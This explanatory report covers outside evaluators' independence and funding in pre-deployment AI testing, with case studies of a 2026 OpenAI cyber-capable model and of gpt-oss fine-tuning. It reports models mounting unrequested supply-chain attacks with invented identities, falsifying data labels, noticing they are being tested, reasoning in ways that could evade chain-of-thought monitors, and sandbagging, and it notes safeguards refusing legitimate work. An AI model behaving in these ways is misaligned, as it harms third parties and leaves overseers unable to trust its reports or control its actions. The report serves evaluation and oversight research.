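# Independence and financial accountability of evaluators in pre-deployment testing of AI systems

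## What is tested, by whom, and what independence means

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer, the company that trained it, releases it to users. Developers do most of this testing themselves. They also bring in evaluators, which are government institutes, non-profits and firms that test the model from outside or review the developer's safety claims. The developer usually summarizes the results in the system card, a report it publishes with the model. Outside testing focuses on severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that deceive their users.

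### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. One common format comes from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a target computer system and gives the model software tools to find it. A program can score the attempt by checking whether the model produced the string. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this among the formats it uses most in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year.

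A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success, because the model may lack the skill or the evaluator may have given it clumsy instructions or the wrong tools. Evaluators therefore put much of their effort into capability elicitation, in which they rewrite prompts, build software around the model, or train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). Elicitation can also inflate a score if the model practises on the tasks used for scoring, so UK AISI keeps practice and scoring tasks separate. It admitted that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might.

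In a safeguard test, testers check whether the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help work. If a model refuses to explain how to commit a particular crime, for example, a tester with expert knowledge rephrases the request, splits it into innocent-looking pieces or wraps it in a story, and records whether the model complies. The developer can then strengthen the model against the attacks that worked. This testing takes skilled people a lot of time, and AISI usually tried each scenario only once.

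The third kind is a review of documents, such as a safety case, without contact with the model. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the sample claim "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A reviewer would look at the tests behind that claim and might notice that they cover textbook knowledge of pathogens, which reveals little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The reviewer might also find that the developer had treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that documents describe a safeguard as its designers intended it, and that the working version may differ.

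None of this testing certifies that a model is safe. AISI considered the science too immature for that, and a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find.

### From training to retesting

Testing can begin during training. Developers save versions of the model, known as checkpoints, and can run quick tests on each. Their staff then run fuller tests on a near-final checkpoint to see whether it has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the developer has defined in advance. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too.

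Outside testing usually takes place in the last weeks before launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators still work on a checkpoint through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers but not see the developer's own systems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days. Evaluators also lose time to software faults and query limits, and developers sometimes update the model during testing, which invalidates the earlier results.

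AISI's plan for its own work shows how a short testing window limits an evaluation. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert probing. Full expert probing, and studies comparing people who use the model with people who use ordinary tools such as internet search, take several more weeks. An evaluator with only a few days can therefore do little beyond the automated tests, which AISI itself rates as low in accuracy.

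The developer then decides whether to release the model, and to whom. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. Monitoring continues once people use the model, and some changes warrant a new test: a major update, a new tool such as web search, fine-tuning for a specialized field, or outsiders finding a better way to draw out what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to be reported with the conditions it depends on, and to expire when those conditions change. Nobody has yet settled how large a change must be for a result to expire.

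### Who runs the tests, and who funds them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the best count so far of who runs and funds these evaluations. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by others, or slightly more than two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of the outside work, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

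The tally of evaluations gives a quick automated test the same weight as a month of expert probing. It also misses any evaluator that a system card leaves out and any funder that nobody has disclosed. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. Concentrated funding is evidence that many evaluators depend on the same few sources, but the mapping has no data on whether that dependence has softened anyone's findings.

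Whether developers do a large share of the testing also depends on the subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources and found that the developers' reporting on effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial.

The field of outside evaluators is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it has a few hundred full-time staff, including more than 100 technical staff at AISI. Philanthropy pays for part of the field and offers an alternative to developers' fees, but it may be becoming less independent of the developers. TNW, a technology news site, reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If much of the next round of grants comes from these assets, evaluators' budgets will rise and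 fall with the value of the companies they test.

### What "independent" can mean

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. In practice, "independence" covers at least five separate things, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

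Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the present arrangement as issuer-pays, in which the party being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator, and compares it to banks paying agencies to rate their securities before 2008. This description doesn't fit the whole field, because some of the money comes from philanthropies and governments. Payment can also give the payer influence over the test itself. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from the research institute Epoch AI, disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. OpenAI owns the questions and can see them with their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back.

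An evaluator may also be tied by ownership to a company with an interest in the result, either because the company owns it or because it holds shares in the company. Epoch AI says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. No developer pays it through those shares, but it gains financially when the industry does well. A government institute has no such holdings, though it may come under political pressure.

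A developer that can choose its own evaluator can pick a lenient one or decide not to have one. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework provides for it when OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% on a criterion for having outsiders replicate its tests, largely because of that discretion. Rules in Illinois and the European Union now limit how much discretion developers have.

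Access to the model and to information limits what even a well-funded and stubborn evaluator can find. Brundage and colleagues grade access to the model in three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). Training data, internal documents and versions of the model that don't refuse requests form a separate category. As of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data or the model's internals, although a few have since worked inside developers with access like an employee's.

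Adan and colleagues show that evaluators can have intellectual control over a test without the access needed to run it. In a 2025 joint exercise among national institutes, Kenyan researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the twelve African projects and three joint exercises that Adan and colleagues coded, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and the coding relied on judgement.

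Developers can influence even the evaluators they don't pay, because evaluators need access to the next model and the developer can refuse it. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might put future access at risk.

The last of the five is editorial control, the evaluator's right to decide what its report says and to publish it. Developers and evaluators usually settle this in private contracts. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive details. The evaluator would keep final control of the report and tell readers whether the cuts affect its conclusions.

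All of these can involve personal ties to developers. Many people who know enough to test advanced models used to work for a developer, may want to again, or own shares in one. An organisation with no financial conflicts of its own can still send a tester whose savings depend on the developer's success.

Readers of a published evaluation can rarely check any of this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside evaluators on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The lowest average score, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Three reports gave a little information about this and the other 17 gave none. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing.

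### The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose the fullest set of remedies. Many of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical obstacles well and also have a stake in the field's growth.

Their rule bars anyone who leads an evaluation from directly holding shares in the company under review. Other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. A complete ban would exclude too many of the few qualified people, and former employees often cannot sell quickly because several leading developers are private companies. Their rule leaves the question of shares held through an index fund for further work.

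An evaluator should not depend materially on any one client for revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same fees, an evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and ten to stay within a 10% limit, but there are few frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators may have to earn money elsewhere.

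They also ask for cooling-off periods when people move between evaluators and developers in either direction, a strict boundary between evaluation and consulting, public registers of interests, and standard contracts. They say pay must not depend on the result, a condition also found in AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations. They doubt this is enough, since an evaluator may still hope for the next contract, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying evaluators.

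How strictly the rules apply depends on the paper's four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an evaluation's conclusions. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, several checkpoints, a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
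| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box, internal records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

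They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend that level as the minimum for advanced models, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 1, ordinary disclosure of conflicts is enough. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods and a spread of clients. Only level 3, which they thought possible in early 2027 at the earliest, requires the money to come from someone other than the developer, so the minimum they recommend for today leaves issuer-pays in place.

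### Ways to make an evaluator answer financially

Rules about conflicts remove reasons to be lenient. Financial accountability adds a cost for careless work, and it can take several forms:

- Withheld fees. A payer can hold back part of the fee until a second check confirms the findings. The payer's identity matters a great deal here, because a developer with the same power could use it against an evaluator whose findings it disliked.
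- Fines. These need an authority with the power to impose them. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI evaluators on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up to police financial auditors after the Enron scandal.
- Liability to those harmed. People whom a model injures could sue the evaluator that vouched for it. Too much exposure might drive evaluators away, so the same proposal would protect those who work in good faith and follow accepted practice.
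- Loss of licence. This requires a licence to lose. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated, would have one.
- Loss of business. No authority has to act, but the effect depends on the customer. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to drop a careless evaluator. A developer in a hurry may prefer to drop a strict one.

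The first of these would hardly affect an evaluator that is funded by grants and charges no fees, and the last would affect it mainly through its donors or through lost access to models. All five depend on whether someone can tell careless work from careful work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second evaluator repeat the job with the same access. This is a form of back-check, an independent measurement that shows whether the first one was accurate.

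## GPT-6 Astra: testing and release in stages

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, on 3 September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Several outside evaluators tested Astra before the release, at least one in only three days.

### From the first warning to the release

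Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

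The warning led to safeguards inside the company, because the framework requires them for a model this capable even when only staff can use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused any internal work that didn't meet the new controls. Before staff could use a new version, it also had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether the model stays within its instructions. The release then began with a period of restricted use inside the company, well before any customer had access. Astra later became more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

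OpenAI had also paused some training after agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but some of its training runs were among those OpenAI stopped for two weeks while it tightened network controls and monitoring. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

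On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during it.

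The strongest evidence came from long tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

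According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI declined to give a date for the broadly available version. The release began two days later and had two tracks:

- Access to the model. A limited set of organisations came first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, promised access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users, and to developers through OpenAI's API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon.
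- Access to advanced cyber work. A small group of testers came first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the safeguards block most of this work.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack when the standard safeguards were on, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI warned that the standard safeguards would also sometimes stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

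*Path to Astra* describes the order of the steps for cyber access but sets no measurable condition for moving between them. On the first track the steps were only days apart, which left little time to learn from the first group. The cyber track is the better example of staging, because OpenAI limited the most dangerous uses to vetted users while it adjusted the safeguards.

### What the outside evaluators found

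On 1 September the public had only OpenAI's own results. OpenAI published summaries of the outside evaluators' findings in the system card on the day of the release. The table shows what the card discloses about the evaluators' working conditions.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Version and safeguards | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, abilities that could help the model evade monitoring | Not given | "Limited", no figure |
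| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; safeguards not given | Three days |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks; refusal of harmful requests | Two checkpoints with filters off; two configurations with safeguards | Not given |
| Irregular | Hacking of real and simulated systems | Not given | Not given |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in web pages, files and other material | Checkpoint with safeguards on | Not given |
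| Four unnamed firms | Ways around the safeguards | Safeguards on, with feedback on which layer blocked a request | Not given |

AISI's findings were less reassuring than OpenAI's. OpenAI tested Astra on extremely hard hacking tasks where it could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI also gave Astra hard hacking tasks, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. AISI counted such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

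No real system was at risk, and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated. AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. OpenAI's reassuring result is also uncertain, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI found no sabotage of safety research.

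OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven "most important things to know" about the launch, and AISI's result is not among them. It says Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. TNW reported that a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 12% and the 29.2% may come from different sets of runs, so they don't show that the behaviour became more common. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's comparison, the opposite of what OpenAI reported, and the system card had not included that comparison.

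Irregular's outside tests of Astra's hacking ability produced a milder result than OpenAI's own tests. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind that the Critical definition covers. OpenAI's staff did see such attacks, after giving Astra up to 64 helper agents and many hours per attempt. The targets differed, and the card doesn't give Irregular's time or computing budget, so readers can't tell from it whether Irregular could have matched OpenAI's result with more of either. The case for a Critical rating would have been weaker if it had rested on Irregular's tests alone.

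The work of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, shows why it matters which version an evaluator gets. SecureBio received an ordinary pre-release checkpoint and a "helpful-only" one that rarely refuses requests, and ran its capability tests on both with OpenAI's filters off. On a test of practical virology, the ordinary checkpoint answered 57.8% of questions correctly, excluding those it refused. This was the highest score SecureBio had recorded. OpenAI reported 63.11% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, but counted every refusal as correct to get an upper limit. Without that adjustment, the score was 55.78%.

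Refusals hardly affect the results for the helpful-only version, which reached 83% of published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from scientific papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

### AEF-1 and the terms of a test

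SecureBio follows a published set of principles in every model assessment. These principles expand on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, under which an evaluator's pay must not depend on the result.

A reader of the system card cannot check whether SecureBio's work on Astra met that condition, because OpenAI's summary omits who paid for the assessment and how. The summary is fairly complete on technical details, identifying the checkpoints, explaining when the filters were on, and noting that one worrying answer about evading DNA screening might not work in practice. But it doesn't give the number of days SecureBio had, and the same information is missing for Irregular, Gray Swan and the four unnamed firms. An evaluator that wants readers to know its terms therefore has to publish them itself.

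### What a short test can miss

Apollo's three-day test of Astra is the clearest case of a short window. In AISI's plan for its own work, the automated stage alone takes between a few days and two weeks. Apollo put Astra in simulated settings where it could deceive people or sabotage a task. In one setting, about research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

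The number of runs matters a great deal when behaviour is this rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With Astra's rate of 0.17%, that gives:

- 84% for 100 runs
- 18% for 1,000 runs
- almost zero for 10,000 runs

If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did with Sol, it would probably have reported no falsified labels at all.

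Apollo completed 10,000 runs despite the short testing window. Automated runs are quick if the developer provides enough capacity, but designing new situations, reading the transcripts and following up on odd results take much longer. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Determining whether this changed the model's behaviour would have required further experiments. Given the short window and this awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

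In AISI's supply-chain test, one change to the instructions lowered the rate from 12% to 0.4%. An evaluator with time for only one version of the instructions would have reported only one of those numbers, however many times it repeated the test. Coverage depends on how many different situations an evaluator can try, and each additional one takes staff time.

AISI also ran out of time to finish testing whether Astra could escape monitoring in practice on longer tasks. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. AISI did measure abilities that could help a model get around this. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared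 with 48% for Sol. Because the tests on longer tasks were incomplete, AISI made no claim about whether monitoring works on Astra overall.

A test can also end before the model has finished. In OpenAI's browser test, the first success took 29 hours, so staff would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. An outside evaluator with three days could fit in one such attempt, or several in parallel with enough computing power, but would have little time to fix a faulty setup and start again.

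### The argument over time and access

Developers have three main reasons to keep outside testing short and narrow, the strongest of which is security. A version of Astra without safeguards could help an attacker break into well-defended systems, and every outside copy or account adds a way for it to leak. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints for its own staff, and it keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal because the details might help attackers.

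The second reason is competition. Developers earn nothing from a finished model until they release it, and rivals may release theirs first. Deep access can also reveal how a developer trains its models. The third reason is the cost of computing power and the developer's own engineers. OpenAI had to do custom engineering to give AISI deep access to its biological safeguards in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", where it may confirm a developer's claims or add independence to the methods. That wording gives developers the same discretion as their own safety frameworks do.

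Evaluators say that limited access makes their results hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, cites the non-profit METR's preliminary evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, o3. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing, and complained of limited access to information about the model. The institute argues that evaluators cannot detect some risks at all if they only send prompts through an API. Apollo had a smaller access problem with Astra. It could read Astra's chain of thought for only two of its three days of testing and had never been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

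OpenAI's own account supports the evaluators' view that better access helps testers find more. Its internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the rules behind its filters, which OpenAI says gave them a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. They found new ways to get Astra to help with cyberattacks, which OpenAI then acted to block. The four outside firms could see only which layer of the safeguards had stopped them, and they found nothing that met OpenAI's threshold for a serious failure. Access may not explain this difference in results, because the outside firms may have tested after the fixes, or the threshold may have excluded smaller problems.

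Security concerns are a good reason to control where and how outsiders test a model, but a weaker reason to give them less time, because an evaluator can work on the developer's premises for a month without taking anything off site. Security concerns can even favour longer relationships. In the 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and helpful-only models, and let it switch off some protections. That arrangement was not tied to a single launch, so AISI could learn the system before the next deadline.

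The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a delay does cost the developer money. But in Astra's case, 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI delayed parts of the work during that time to strengthen its safeguards. Outside evaluators could have spent some of those days testing earlier checkpoints, although they would still have needed time with the final version.

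### A release that OpenAI held back

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This counts against the view that a developer's own tests exist only to justify a launch.

AISI had reported a failure of the same general kind in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released anyway. The cases differ because OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-6 Astra to be an improvement on its predecessor, and OpenAI had added monitoring to catch what training missed. OpenAI made the decision in both cases. Its leadership approved GPT-6 Astra's safeguards after a recommendation from an internal safety group, and the outside evaluators contributed evidence but had no vote.

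## OpenAI's gpt-oss: fine-tuning a model before release to find what it could do

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and can still restrict GPT-6 Astra, because it controls who uses them. It gave up that control over gpt-oss, a pair of text-only models whose weights it published on 5 August 2025 for anyone to download. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in the dangerous fields of biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. Three outside reviewers commented on the method.

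### What a test of the released version leaves out

A model can score below its potential because it refuses to answer, has had little training with the tools a task requires, or is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Further training can fix all three problems at a small fraction of the cost of building the model.

With a closed model, the developer decides whether customers can do such training, and it can close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It loses both controls once the weights are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could then train the models to ignore their safety rules, and that OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access. A developer that underestimates a closed model can correct the mistake later, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

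On one set of questions about creating biological threats, human experts scored about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what the model can do once someone has trained it to stop refusing.

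### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models and how much more capable a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

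OpenAI's researchers called their approach malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They also gave it extra training in either biology, using a web browser, or cybersecurity, using hacking competitions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

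OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had rated below High, the level under Critical in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too. The team also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see what attackers could already download.

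Fine-tuning substantially improved many of the biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it led by a single point. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had added training for that skill. On four tests from SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by about three to five points.

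In the model card, o3 scores higher than gpt-oss on the one test where gpt-oss leads in the paper. The paper's scores come from a near-final checkpoint and the card's come from the release version, so they are not exactly comparable. A one-point difference hardly matters here, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold is judged to have crossed it.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

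The team tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four points. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. These results date from August 2025, about a year before OpenAI's Astra was breaking into well-defended software.

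Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have found the model's full capabilities. Their training dataset was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had, but doesn't help establish how dangerous it was in absolute terms.

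OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model, alongside considerations such as threat models and available safeguards. The decision therefore rested partly on the claims that gpt-oss was below High and that it did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

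The second claim can be true of every release in a series even as the series as a whole becomes dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The baseline for comparison also changed during their study, when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI cited both models as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier.

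### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had one hour to question the researchers. The preliminary results they saw came from a different model, o4-mini. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss, but METR only reviewed documents.

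METR (2025) describes its scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it improved elicitation or added a test, concerned catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology start-up heavily retraining the model for its own work and then publishing the new weights.

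OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, built a new troubleshooting test from unpublished procedures, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. It declined to rerun every test with stronger supporting software because it expected little gain. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA, a test of whether models can find errors in published procedures, from its risk thresholds.

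METR alone made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled. It considered the sixth, on how OpenAI decides that a model has High capability, only partly addressed.

That sixth request matters for the comparison with o3. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so much seemed to depend on that one test. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they cannot check whether OpenAI was right to place o3 below High.

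METR published its account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the comparison concerned the same disputed criteria, so readers cannot see how OpenAI's treatment of them changed between the two versions.

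### Earlier work on fine-tuning as a test

In 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to several versions of GPT-4 for one of the first outside tests of a frontier model. ARC could not fine-tune these versions and did not receive the final one. OpenAI's system card, which METR later quoted, stated that reliably judging the model's risky emergent abilities would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. METR asked people not to call the work an audit, since it had no right to disclose its findings and no formal part in the release decision.

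In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI did the missing fine-tuning itself, and the outsiders commented on the plan. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson and colleagues (2023), had already given a general reason to expect large gains from such work. It surveyed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as teaching the model to use a browser, and estimated that most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

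OpenAI's biology results support that finding, but its cybersecurity results show a limit. Extra hacking practice did little, which did not surprise Wallace and colleagues because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work through long tasks. Taking the most common of several answers, another inexpensive technique, did not help in biology either. As developers do more of this work before release, outsiders may gain less from the same techniques.

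Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning as a check for hidden abilities. They built "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password reveals the model's true ability, so researchers can measure how much of it fine-tuning recovers without the password. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples often recovered it fully, and training on one task could also recover ability on others.

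*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the first result and cast doubt on the second. UK AISI led the work with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, some of which hid abilities, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly when it wasn't allowed to train the models, and two when it was.

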